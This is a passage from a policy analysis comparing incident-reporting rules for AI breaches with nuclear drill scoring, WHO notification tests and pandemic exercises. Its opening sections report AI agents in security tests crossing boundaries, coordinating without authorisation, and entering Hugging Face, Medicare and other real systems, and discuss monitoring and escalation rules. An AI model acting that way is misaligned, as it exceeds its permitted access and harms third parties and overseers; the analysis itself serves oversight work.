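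The public learned far more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure than it would have from the legal form. OpenAI published a dated technical report dozens of pages long, while SB 53 requires a short plain-language statement. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could have concealed only its own part in it. OpenAI also decided what METR could examine. The breach therefore did not test how SB 53 works when the victim has noticed nothing or the developer would rather not disclose.

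### OpenAI's new escalation rule

OpenAI is also changing its rules for escalating warnings inside the company. Its planned triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and breaking through another organisation's security. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

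Under the old arrangements, the responders advised that the test could continue. Given the facts of 27 June, the new rule would probably have reversed that decision. The responders knew that agents were using a server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false. They would have had to pause the test if OpenAI ranked the alert among the most severe.

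OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible but weak evidence, because the company designed its changes after studying this breach. A better test would run the new triggers on older alerts that staff had judged harmless and count how many would be escalated. OpenAI's outline of the protocol includes notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but does not mention telling a regulator.

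### Months before discovery

A case involving Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, shows even more clearly why it matters when a reporting deadline starts to run. AI agents gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. The developer discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Under a rule that allows 15 days from discovery, a report on 10 September would be on time only if the developer discovered the incident on or after 26 August. Cutting the limit from 15 days to New York's 72 hours would bring the report forward by 12 days at most. A deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten the period before discovery, which lasted at least 44 days. SB 53 may not have covered the incident, since most of the kinds of incident it covers require an injury.

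Other breaches that began in tests or research runs took as long to surface. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Kyla Guru, one of its policy managers, told the August hearing that the company found these cases when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review about 141,000 test logs (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026)). According to Mission Local, Reuters did not link OpenAI to the May hijacking of a German website until September.

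Such delays arise partly because real attacks are hard to spot among simulated ones. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the developers' models it was testing had acted against real systems in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring software flags most of what a model does in a hacking test, including the attacks it is supposed to make. Part of the delay is also deliberate, as Irregular held back its own account until its customers had made their public statements.

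Starting the clock at the first automated alert would therefore send regulators too many reports of tests that were working as planned. A more practical starting point is when staff confirm that an agent has crossed a boundary the test was meant to enforce. For the Hugging Face breach, the clock would then have started by 27 June instead of on 20 July. This change would not have helped in the Medicare case, where the developer found nothing until August. A duty to search the logs every month would have done more, because a search in mid-July could have found the access four weeks after it happened.

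## Nuclear plants: emergency drills that are scored

Operators at an American nuclear power plant have 15 minutes to declare the right class of emergency after control-room instruments show that a reading has passed a set level. The 15 minutes start even if nobody notices the reading. Plants practise these decisions in drills, score themselves, and send the scores as percentages to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which uses them to help decide how closely to supervise each plant.

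### From a reading to an emergency class

The NRC's *Emergency Classification* describes four classes for power plants, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Class | State of the plant | Release expected off site | What the declaration sets in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety could decline, or there are signs of a security threat | None that needs a response, unless safety systems get worse | Operations staff stand ready |
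| Alert | Safety has declined substantially or could do so, or a security event threatens staff or equipment | Minimal | Emergency staff stand ready, and outside authorities receive current information |
| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Below federal guideline doses beyond the site boundary | Emergency centres open, and monitoring teams go out |
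| General Emergency | The reactor core has suffered substantial damage or shortly will, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Probably above the guideline doses beyond the site | Protective measures for the public, planned in advance |

Operators may therefore have to declare an emergency and call the state even when nobody has been hurt. Real declarations are rare and mostly for minor events. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* counts 29 Unusual Events and three Alerts in 2013, and nothing more serious.

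The threshold that puts an event in a class is called an emergency action level. It can be an instrument reading or a condition that operators can observe. Many plants take theirs from a standard scheme written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. In a draft of the scheme's seventh revision, NEI states that all plants using it should give similar events the same class.

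Even measurable thresholds need revision. One threshold requires a Site Area Emergency when the operators of a boiling-water reactor can no longer cool its core adequately. In 2026 the NRC considered a question about how to define that state. The proposed answer allows plants to require two signs together. Operators must be unable to restore the reactor's water level to a set minimum and unable to restore the flow of steam through the core. The second condition makes the threshold harder to meet. It also matches operators' emergency procedures, so they would not have to use two definitions of inadequate cooling at once.

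The lowest thresholds determine whether an event counts as an emergency. For a release of radioactive material, NEI (2024) argues that the lower limit should be a dose of 10 millirem. The Environmental Protection Agency advises protecting the public at doses of 1 to 5 rem, so this limit is 1% of the bottom of that range. A plant may still have to report a smaller release to the NRC under ordinary radiation rules, so reporting and escalation follow separate rules.

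### How a drill earns a percentage

NEI also publishes the scoring rules, which it produces with the regulator. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, plants used the seventh revision from October 2013 through 2024 and have used the eighth since then. The eighth revision includes rulings on several disputed points, such as whether automated notifications count. The NRC's *Archived FAQs* lists these rulings.

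The seventh revision, NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), explains the Drill/Exercise Performance indicator in detail. Staff can earn or lose credit for three kinds of decision, and each occasion for one is an "opportunity":

- classifying the emergency, within 15 minutes of the moment when the available readings reach an action level;
- notifying the authorities, by reaching the first state or local agency within 15 minutes of the declaration;
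- recommending protective action, such as evacuation or shelter, within 15 minutes of having the data.

A General Emergency gives four opportunities, because the plant has to classify it, notify the state, develop a recommendation and notify the state of the recommendation. Operators may not use the 15 minutes for classifying to avoid a declaration by repairing the fault. Some states have agreed to a different time limit for notification, such as an hour, and plants there use that limit.

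A classification counts as accurate only if it follows the plant's approved emergency plan. A notification form has to give the right class, action level, time, affected areas and several other facts, including whether radioactive material is escaping. A small error in the wind speed doesn't matter unless it would lead to the wrong recommendation, but leaving out whether the event is real or a drill always counts as a failure.

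A crew's score falls if it doesn't recognise an action level in time or if it declares an emergency when the plant hasn't reached one. However, a crew gets no credit for correctly declaring no emergency, since only expected declarations count as opportunities. The indicator therefore can't provide a false-alarm rate, and a crew starting a drill can be fairly sure that an emergency is coming.

Several rules keep plants from inflating their scores. If the person running the drill gives a hint, the crew fails that opportunity. The plant has to name in advance the drills that will count, and can't drop one because it went badly. Real emergencies count as well. If operators learn afterwards that the plant had briefly passed an action level, they fail if their instruments showed it at the time. If the instruments didn't show it, the event doesn't count, so the indicator measures whether people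 recognise the evidence in front of them, not whether the plant's sensors are good enough.

The table follows an invented drill.

| Decision | Time runs from | Completed | Minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an Alert | 09:00 | 09:12 | 12 | Success |
| Notify the state of the Alert | 09:12 | 09:23 | 11 | Success |
| Declare a Site Area Emergency | 10:30 | 10:48 | 18 | Failure |
| Notify the state of the Site Area Emergency | 10:48 | 10:58 | 10 | Success |
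| Declare a General Emergency | 11:20 | 11:30 | 10 | Success |
| Notify the state of the General Emergency | 11:30 | 11:41 | 11 | Success |
| Recommend an evacuation | 11:25 | 11:38 | 13 | Success |
| Notify the state of the recommendation | 11:38 | 11:57 | 19 | Failure |

The crew succeeds in six of eight opportunities. The state hears about the Site Area Emergency 28 minutes after the reading passed its level, which is within the 30 minutes that the two limits allow together, but the late declaration is still a failure. The indicator then combines this drill with everything else from the last two years:

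indicator = 100 × (timely and accurate decisions in the last eight quarters) / (all opportunities in the last eight quarters)

If the plant had 92 other opportunities in that period and succeeded in 83 of them, its score is 100 × (83 + 6) / (92 + 8), or 89%.

A score of 90% or more puts a plant in the Green band, where it corrects its own weaknesses and the NRC does only its routine inspections. Below 90% the plant is White and may face closer oversight. Below 70% it is Yellow, and the NRC must take specific action. Drills have no Red band because the NRC had no basis for saying that a particular score makes a plant too dangerous to run.

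The invented plant is White, one percentage point below Green. It could schedule 20 more opportunities before its oldest results expire, succeed in 19, and return to Green with 108 out of 120. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) records that some staff worried about this effect and discussed capping the number of opportunities. They decided against a cap because the purpose is to make crews proficient, and a plant that schedules extra drills to raise its score also gives its crews more practice.

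### Where the 90% came from

NRC staff based the threshold on inspection reports from exercises held between 1994 and 1997. The inspectors had not scored individual decisions, so the staff assumed that each exercise contained 10 opportunities and counted each one as a success unless the inspectors had reported a problem. That produced 51 failures in about 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%.

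The staff then calculated a standard deviation by taking the square root of the success rate, which they gave as 9.7 percentage points. Subtracting it once from 96% gave about 87%, which they rounded up to 90%, and subtracting it three times gave about 67%, which they rounded up to 70%. The NRC acknowledges that this may not be rigorous. The square root of a percentage doesn't in fact measure how much scores vary. For a success rate p over n independent opportunities, the usual formula is:

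standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a success rate of 96.4% and 120 opportunities over two years, the standard deviation is 1.7 percentage points. The 90% threshold is nearly four standard deviations below the average, although the staff had aimed for about one. A plant that performed at the 1990s average would have less than one chance in 1,000 of falling below 90% through bad luck. Its failure rate would have to almost triple, from 3.6% to 10%, before it left the Green band. Real scores vary more, because a confused crew tends to make several mistakes in the same drill.

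A group of experts from the NRC, the states and the industry also approved 90% as a high standard that still left plants some room to manage their own problems. This is a reasonable argument for 90% that doesn't depend on the statistics.

A plant can also score well on the single percentage while repeatedly failing at one task. The NRC first planned separate indicators for classification, notification and recommendations to protect the public, such as evacuation. It expected about 60 opportunities a year at a plant with one reactor (its stated assumptions actually give about 52) and decided that this was too few to divide. Only five of the 60 are recommendations. A plant that got all 10 of its recommendations wrong over two years and everything else right would score 110 out of 120, or 92%, and be rated Green. An inspector watching a full exercise would probably notice the errors.

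### A decade of passing scores

Every American plant seems to have kept its drill score above 90% for at least 10 years, though the evidence is indirect. Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, states in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that every indicator outside the Green band from 2015 to 2024 involved disturbances in the running of a plant, such as sudden shutdowns. This implies that no drill score fell outside the band.

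Either the crews have become very good or the measure is too easy to pass. The industry's other results have improved. King reports that plants have had about half as many emergency shutdowns a year since 2020 as in the first five years of the current oversight system, which began in 2000. This drop shows that plants run more smoothly, but it is weak evidence that a crew would classify a severe accident correctly.

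Some early evidence also suggests that the indicator could distinguish between plants. When the NRC tried it on data from 70 plants for 1994 to 1997, it generally identified those whose emergency preparedness the agency already believed was getting worse. This is a weak test, since both the data and the belief probably came from the agency's inspections. The indicator also can't separate good plants from mediocre ones once all of them are rated Green.

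Scores could stay high without good judgement if participants already know the scenario. Plants don't have to write a new scenario for every drill or team. They have to keep scenarios reasonably confidential, but a drill can remain valid even if some information leaks, and the plant itself decides when so much has leaked that results should be removed. NEI warns about people who help run a scenario and later take part in it as players.

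The NRC foresaw a more deliberate version of the problem, in which a plant coaches one team through several dress rehearsals and sends it to the exercise every year. To discourage this, the agency added a second indicator: the share of people in key emergency positions who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the last eight quarters. The Green band starts at 80%. However, people can earn this credit as coaches or evaluators, and nobody has to make a scored decision personally because the crew is scored as a whole. A plant can therefore be Green on both indicators even if some people on its roster have never classified an emergency under pressure.

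The percentages combine results from new and reused scenarios, so it is unknown how much familiarity raises the scores. A plant could estimate the effect by giving one crew a new scenario and a similar crew a reused one, then comparing their results over several drills.

Another shortcut is to have people waiting at their posts before the drill starts. An official sitting beside the telephone will notify the state faster than one who has to drive to the emergency centre. Under an inspection procedure the NRC (2026) issued on 1 July 2026, plants typically may not place players in advance and must document any exception.

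NEI's draft *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023) proposes instead counting the times a plant failed to meet an objective in a drill or exercise over eight quarters. One failure or none would be Green, and two or more would be Yellow. Holding more drills would no longer make a failure count for less, but each drill would be another chance to fail, so a plant close to the limit would have a reason to hold fewer.

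### Fewer checks by the regulator

The plants do most of the scoring themselves, and they submit the data voluntarily. The NRC's inspectors watch a full exercise at each plant every two years. Under NRC procedure, they judge the plant's own critique as well as the crew's performance, with emphasis on classification, notification and recommendations. If a plant marks a crew's mistake as a success, its other scores may also be wrong.

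In 2026 the NRC approved inspections every two years, instead of every year, of drill evaluation, changes to action levels and the upkeep of emergency plans, according to a law firm's account, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). King had also proposed checking the emergency indicators' data every two years. The approved changes are part of a package that the NRC expects to cut routine inspection hours by 38%.

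The agency's reason is that inspections in such areas took a lot of time and found very little. In its explanation of the package, the NRC says that plants have strong emergency preparedness practices. The argument is sensible if the inspectors were looking hard enough to find problems. The original threshold rested on a similar assumption, because staff counted every decision as a success unless an inspector had objected. Fewer inspections will tend to produce fewer objections even if the crews have not improved.

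### Why a nuclear drill can have a right answer

A drill can be scored because a reactor's condition is largely described by numbers. A simulator can show the crew a falling water level and a rising radiation reading, and its log records the minute each passed an action level. Before the drill, the scenario's writers can work out the expected emergency class from a plan that the plant and its regulator have already accepted.

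The expected answer may no longer fit if the crew departs from the scenario, for example by repairing a pump that was supposed to stay broken or declaring a higher emergency class early out of caution. Evaluators then have to decide whether the classification suited the event as the crew saw it, and record their reasons so that an NRC inspector can review them. Real emergencies are harder to score because nobody has prepared an answer. A crew might declare an emergency based on the readings it has, and the plant might retract the declaration once engineers learn more. In January 2020, NEI and the NRC agreed on guidance for scoring such cases, but a year later NEI was still clarifying its wording at the NRC's request.

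Scores from different plants are not perfectly comparable, because plants negotiate their notification forms with the local authorities and the forms differ. NEI (2018) acknowledged that one site may have to assess the accuracy of an entry that another site's form does not include.

The system also depends on staff who practise often. The NRC estimated 60 opportunities a year by assuming six crews of operators, each with two training sessions a year that included emergency decisions, and seven full-scale drills every two years. Plants already needed simulators and regular training to run a reactor, so scoring the emergency decisions added relatively little work. The score covers only the plant's actions, up to the call to the authorities. FEMA separately evaluates whether the surrounding communities could act on the warning.

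### Warnings between countries

After Chernobyl in 1986, governments agreed a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a country to warn others, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, when an accident has caused or may cause a radioactive release that crosses a border and could matter for another country's safety. The agency tests the arrangements under this treaty and a companion treaty on assistance in a series called the Convention Exercises, or ConvEx.

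The exercises have three levels. ConvEx-1 checks whether national contact points are available and respond to messages. In ConvEx-2, countries practise particular tasks, such as filling in the reporting forms or arranging help. ConvEx-3 is a full-scale exercise, held every few years, in which many countries and international organisations respond to a simulated severe emergency.

Organisers can score a country's contact point as pass or fail on whether it answers a message in time. The decision to send the first warning is harder to score, because the treaty sets no dose or instrument reading at which a release becomes significant for a neighbour. A severe simulated accident does little to test that decision, since it leaves little doubt that the treaty applies. To test the threshold, organisers would have to simulate a smaller release near a border, with an uncertain wind forecast, and compare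 which governments would send a warning and when.

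## Public health: written cases that test when countries must notify the WHO

The nuclear treaty leaves each government to decide when a release matters to its neighbours. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, include a written test for a similar decision. A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event that may be "a public health emergency of international concern", and it uses a flowchart in Annex 2 to decide whether an event qualifies. Researchers have tested the flowchart by having officials from 142 countries apply it to invented events, with an expert panel providing the reference answers. Their study is probably the best model for a scored test of an AI reporting rule.

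### Four diseases and four questions

The flowchart, titled *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, starts with whatever a country's surveillance system has detected. The country must always notify WHO of a case of smallpox, wild polio, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) or human influenza of a new subtype. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this idea for their immediate triggers. Cholera, plague, yellow fever and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola also appear by name, but they only oblige the country to answer four questions. The same applies to any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause:

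- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO. Otherwise it does not notify "at this stage" and reassesses when it learns more. This keeps uncertain cases open, as Gomez and colleagues wanted for incidents such as the alleged ricin plot.

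National authorities have 48 hours to assess reports of urgent events and must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, according to PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas. Because the assessment is also time-limited, a government can't postpone the notification deadline by investigating slowly, the way a company might under New York's RAISE Act.

The table applies the questions to an invented outbreak of food poisoning.

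| Day | What officials know | Serious? | Unusual? | Spread? | Restrictions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thirty wedding guests have diarrhoea, and none is badly ill | No | No | No | No | Reassess later |
| 4 | A laboratory finds salmonella, and two guests have died | Yes | No | No | No | Reassess later |
| 6 | The source is a cheese that the factory exports to three countries | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Notify |

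If the investigators' report reaches the national authorities on day 6, they have until day 8 to assess it and until day 9 to notify the WHO. Both new yes answers come from the exports alone. If the factory sold its cheese only in the local district, the outbreak would still have only one yes answer however long it lasted, unless it became unusual. In another variant, the laboratory finds on day 4 that no antibiotic works against the bacteria. Officials who consider that unusual would have to notify the WHO two days earlier, but others might argue that it isn't unusual because doctors have expected such resistance for years.

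Written cases helped shape the instrument before countries adopted it. PPHSN (2017), a Pacific disease surveillance network, posted a 2003 worksheet in which officials test a prototype from the Swedish Institute for Infectious Diseases on several outbreak scenarios.

### Ten invented events and 142 countries

Each country has a National Focal Point, an office that WHO should be able to reach at any hour. In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues invited 193 of these offices to judge 10 short descriptions of invented events. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 countries (74%) replied. WHO paid for the study and employed two of its authors.

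The events included a pneumonia that killed health workers, arsenic in drinking water, a moderate rise in dengue fever, a case of wild polio, injuries from an accidental explosion and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. For each event, respondents answered the four questions, gave their personal opinion and decided whether the Regulations required notification. Seven public health experts judged the same events independently. An answer counted as the standard if at least five of the seven experts gave it.

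| Panel's answer | Events | Countries that agreed with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | 5 | Median 82%, range 76% to 91% |
| Don't notify | 4 | Median 51%, range 42% to 60% |
| No clear answer (foot-and-mouth disease) | 1 | No standard, but 78% of countries would notify |

Agreement among the countries followed the same pattern. The median share of countries giving the most common answer was 78% over all 10 events, 80% for the six that most countries clearly wanted to notify, and only 55% for the other four. If 55% of countries give one answer and the rest give the opposite, two countries chosen at random agree about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505), about as often as if they had answered at random. At 80%, they agree 68% of the time.

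The typical country caught four of the five events that the panel would notify, but raised false alarms on two of the four that it wouldn't. On average, countries matched the panel on 6.19 of the nine events with a standard answer. An official who answered "notify" every time would have matched it on five.

The explosion case shows how the rule itself can produce false alarms. Respondents largely agreed that the explosion posed no risk of international spread or restrictions, yet no more than 60% agreed with the panel that it wasn't notifiable. Many of the others probably considered it both serious and unexpected, which is enough to require notification under the rule even when an event doesn't concern other countries.

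### When officials broke the rule

About 64% of the focal points disregarded the two-yes rule at least once, and 15% of all decisions went against it. On average, respondents gave two or more yes answers in 71% of cases but considered only 66% notifiable. Their judgement matched the panel's slightly better than the rule would have. If they had followed the rule strictly, the typical country would have raised false alarms on three of the four harmless events instead of two, without catching significantly more of the other events.

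The experts always followed the rule when it applied, so they must have avoided those false alarms by answering yes to fewer questions. The problem is therefore mostly how people interpret words such as "serious". Haustein and colleagues found this only because they recorded each answer as well as the final decision.

Respondents disagreed about the dengue case because the flowchart doesn't specify how large a rise counts as serious. Most agreed on how serious an infection with a bacterium resistant to all antibiotics was, so the decision depended on whether such resistance is unusual. Five of the 10 most even splits were over the risk of international spread. In the pneumonia case, an official could consider what a SARS-like disease might do over several months, or only whether an infected person was about to board a plane. The experts were divided too, with no clear majority on nine of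 the 36 combinations of question and event.

Agreement with the panel was higher among countries that used Annex 2 more often and among richer countries, but these two factors explained only 15% of the variation in scores. In the previous year, 18% of respondents had not used Annex 2, and another 51% had used it less than once a month.

Haustein and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's answers can't be universally correct, that short texts simplify real events, and that respondents may have preferred an unnecessary notification to a missed one. They also wrote the cases, so the study is much better evidence of where the wording causes disagreement than of a general error rate.

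### A larger test on real outbreaks

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) was a later study that came close to a replication, but it used real outbreaks and one investigator instead of the officials. The investigator applied the four questions strictly to 175 past events from a published list, using only information from the time of each event. Three experts who didn't know the investigator's decisions then judged whether each event had turned out to be of international concern.

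| Test | Events | Notifiable events caught | Other events wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished workshop, 2006 | 10 | 100% | 45% |
| Haustein and colleagues, typical country | 9 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Edelstein and colleagues | 175 | 44 of 46 (96%) | 80 of 129 (62%) |

All three tests produced few misses and many false alarms. In the largest, the investigator would have notified the WHO of 124 events, of which only 44 proved to be of international concern.

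But the reference answers in the last row come from experts whom Edelstein and colleagues asked what had actually happened, whereas the Geneva panel judged whether a country should notify. The Regulations cover events that "may" become an emergency, so if doctors contain a dangerous outbreak in time, the notification was correct even though this study counts it as a false alarm. The 62% therefore overstates how many reports would be pointless. The investigator may also have recognised famous outbreaks, which would inflate the catch rate.

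The investigator's answers matched the experts' later view in only 50% of cases on seriousness and 58% on unusualness, compared with 81% on international spread and 96% on restrictions. Edelstein and colleagues recommend tightening the questions on seriousness and unusualness if WHO needs fewer false alarms. Officials had disagreed most about spread in the invented cases, but those cases measured whether officials agree with each other rather than whether one person's predictions come true.

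Both studies conclude that the false alarms do little harm as long as countries send few notifications. WHO already sorts through far more material than these notifications. PAHO gives monthly averages of 1,000 relevant signals, 35 new events and five rapid risk assessments.

WHO had already added case scenarios to its guidance on Annex 2 after an expert review in October 2008, and PAHO noted that the findings of the first studies would be considered later. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 133 focal points, in which 68% asked for more training cases, 50% asked for numerical thresholds for particular diseases, and 88% rated their own knowledge of Annex 2 as good or excellent. Haustein and colleagues surveyed the same group of offices at about the same time, and most of their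 respondents broke Annex 2's central rule at least once, so asking staff whether they understand a reporting rule is a poor substitute for giving them cases.

### Exercise Crystal

WHO's Western Pacific office has run Exercise Crystal, a live test of notification, almost every year since 2008. It skipped 2009, when a real influenza pandemic kept the same channels busy. In the exercise, focal points receive news of an invented event and must answer messages, notify WHO and help draft an entry for a secure website that all countries' focal points can read. WHO's *Getting ready for the next pandemic* (2025) describes participants in the December 2025 exercise responding in real time to information about an invented respiratory illness.

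The organisers record whether each country completes a task during the exercise. The table gives average results for 2008 to 2024, although the organisers did not measure every task each year.

| Task | Average share of participants | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Be reachable by email | 99% | 100% |
| Be reachable by telephone | 64% | 60% |
| Join a conference call | 73% | 100% |
| Notify WHO of the event | 80% | 57% |
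| Provide information for the website | 77% | 89% |
| Contact another agency or sector | 73% | 66% |

The clearest finding is that more than a third of participants typically couldn't be reached by telephone, even though focal points are supposed to be available around the clock. There has been no steady improvement. The true share who can't be reached may be higher, since on average 22% of invited countries and areas did not take part.

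The notification rate rose from 28% in 2011 to over 90% in 2022 and 2023, but fell sharply in 2024, when the scenario was an outbreak of the insect-borne Oropouche virus. Fifteen of the 35 participants that year sent no notification. They may have run out of time or decided that the event didn't merit two yes answers. The published figures count either as a failure to notify.

Crystal involves some judgement, since WHO's listed objectives for 2018 included practising assessment with Annex 2. But at least five of the exercises were about a new form of influenza, and a human case of a new subtype is always notifiable, so participants who recognised it didn't need Annex 2's four questions. The results also don't include a harmless event that a country should not have reported, so Crystal can't measure false alarms.

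The survey has the opposite weakness. Its respondents had all the facts on one page and could take their time, and it did not test whether they could contact WHO. Someone could score nine out of nine and still fail to get a message out on a Sunday. Crystal's organisers could easily combine the two designs by sending some countries a borderline event and others a harmless one, and asking each official to record their answers to the four questions before sending anything. If a country then failed to notify WHO, the organisers could tell whether the channel was broken or the official had read the rule differently.

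### Did the exercises predict prompt notification?

The published results can't show whether the countries that did well also notify faster in real outbreaks, because the survey was anonymous and the figures for Crystal cover the region as a whole. Focal points in general caught four out of five notifiable events in the written cases, but a WHO audit at about the same time found that they were "not yet a major source of early information". Haustein and colleagues attribute this to barriers inside countries, such as weak surveillance or political and economic concerns, not to a fault in Annex 2. That is plausible, though officials may also notify more readily in a written case than in a real outbreak.

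Between September 2006 and January 2017, WHO's Western Pacific office received 89 notifications of potential emergencies, or about three from each of the region's 27 countries on average. Thirty-two of them concerned the 2009 influenza pandemic. In the same period, the office asked countries 13 times to verify events it had heard about elsewhere, and it found evidence of a reply within 24 hours in eight of those cases. These numbers omit some requests that went through WHO's country offices.

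Countries do sometimes notify WHO promptly. China confirmed the H7N9 strain of bird flu in the laboratory on 31 March 2013 and notified WHO the next day. In March 2016, a German laboratory identified Lassa fever in a patient who had worked at a hospital in Togo, and Germany officially reported the case a day later, according to *Control measures following a case of imported Lassa fever from Togo*. A surgeon who had treated the patient in Togo then fell ill, was evacuated to the United States and tested positive. Both countries reported quickly once a laboratory had a result, but these dates would not reveal a delay before that result. Germany also had relatively little to lose by reporting, since the infection had come from abroad.

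The costs of notifying fall mainly on a country whose exports or tourism are at risk. When Anema and colleagues asked about early communication with WHO, 28% of focal points worried about unnecessary media attention, 25% about alarming their own government and 18% about unnecessary travel or trade restrictions. In a 2019 survey, *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, only 5% said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The true share may be higher, because this is awkward to admit to researchers working on the Regulations.

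The fourth question makes this conflict worse, because a likely trade ban counts in favour of notifying but is also a government's strongest reason to keep quiet. In the invented cheese outbreak, the trade ministry would want to protect the same exports that make notification compulsory on day 6.

Neither the written cases nor Crystal puts much pressure on the decision to notify WHO. Forty per cent of the focal points in Anema and colleagues' survey needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify, but the written cases required no clearance. In Crystal, participants can contact a WHO staff member who plays the other government departments. The 2015 exercise included a discussion of the effects on travel and trade, but no real exports were at stake. These exercises are also narrower than pandemic response exercises because they end soon after WHO is notified.

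### What the amended Regulations change

Countries agreed on amendments to the regulations in 2024, and these have been in force since 19 September 2025. They apply to 182 of the 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States* (2024) reproduces the changes to the articles. Countries must still assess events with Annex 2 of the regulations and notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

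The main change for borderline events is that a country "should", rather than "may", keep WHO informed about events that don't require notification, especially when it has too little information to complete the flowchart. This encourages an official who can answer yes to one question but doesn't know the answers to the other three to call WHO before it is clear whether notification is required. "Should" is still weaker than the "shall" that governs notification, so a country that stays silent may not have broken the rule.

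Each country must also name a National IHR Authority, which can be the same body as the focal point, to coordinate how it carries out the Regulations. A separate authority with more influence over other ministries could speed up clearance, or it could become one more office that has to approve the message. Crystal could test which happens by having participants contact the real authority instead of a WHO stand-in.

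The amendments also create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which WHO's Director-General declares. This is an escalation rule for WHO and does not change countries' duty to notify WHO within 24 hours.

Another change reduces what a government gains by refusing to cooperate. WHO can already act on reports from other sources, and it offers to help a country assess an event that may be an emergency. If the country declines, WHO now "should", rather than "may", share what it knows with other governments when the size of the risk justifies it, taking the country's views into account.

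## Pandemic exercises before 2020 and what was done with their findings

Before 2020, the British and American governments rehearsed the stage of a pandemic when hospitals fill up and ministers have to ration care, which WHO's notification tests leave out. Britain ran Exercise Cygnus in October 2016, and the United States ran Crimson Contagion in August 2019, about five months before COVID-19 arrived. In Britain, a public inquiry has since compared what the exercises found with what went wrong in the pandemic.

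### Exercise Cygnus

Cygnus began in the seventh week of an invented influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. In the scenario, the government had ordered a vaccine but didn't have it yet. More than 950 people took part over three days. They came from the health service, the Department of Health and 12 other departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, in which councils, emergency services and other local bodies plan for disasters together.

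Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes a "command post exercise", in which most participants stayed at their usual workplaces and communicated by email and telephone. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The agency concluded that the command structure was sound but that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

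The division of authority between the four nations was unclear. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments felt left out of key decisions, such as the release of a stockpile of the antiviral drug Relenza. This was partly because the organisers, for logistical reasons, had not scheduled the usual meeting of the four health ministers. Coordination might therefore have been better in a real pandemic.

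The clearest gap in escalation concerned "population-based triage", in which hospitals that have run out of beds or staff reserve treatment for patients who are likely to benefit. Officials considered introducing it on the first day. NHS England had drafted proposals, but after the exercise Public Health England said further work was still needed on what would trigger the change and who would decide on it.

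Information was scattered too. The national strategy came with at least eight other documents, and some plans relied on organisations that no longer existed. During the exercise, NHS England told the public that it had suspended planned surgery and expected hospitals to fill within days, while Public Health England repeated its original advice. One of Public Health England's regional messages assured people that the country was well prepared and had "robust plans", but the exercise showed that it was not well prepared.

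### Fourteen unfinished lessons out of 22

Public Health England grouped 22 detailed lessons under four broad findings. The table shows what had been done about each finding by mid-2020, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* and a government progress table released by the Inquiry (2023).

| What Cygnus found lacking | Position by mid-2020 |
|---|---|
| One document explaining who does what in a pandemic | Not written. Officials had left it until last, then paused it to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal |
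| Emergency legislation | A draft bill, which became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020 |
| Knowledge of how the public would react | Standby research contracts, one of which officials activated for COVID-19, and an ethics advisory group |
| Capacity to expand hospitals, social care and services for the dead | Better plans for excess deaths, but unfinished plans for health and social care |

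In June 2020 the government considered eight of the 22 lessons fully addressed, six partly addressed and eight still in progress, so the Inquiry counts 14 as incomplete. In *About Exercise Cygnus*, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) says that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward", and a minister told Parliament in October 2020 that the government had acted on each one (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 20th October 2020*, 2020). Both accounts can be correct, because the government can act on a lesson without fully addressing it.

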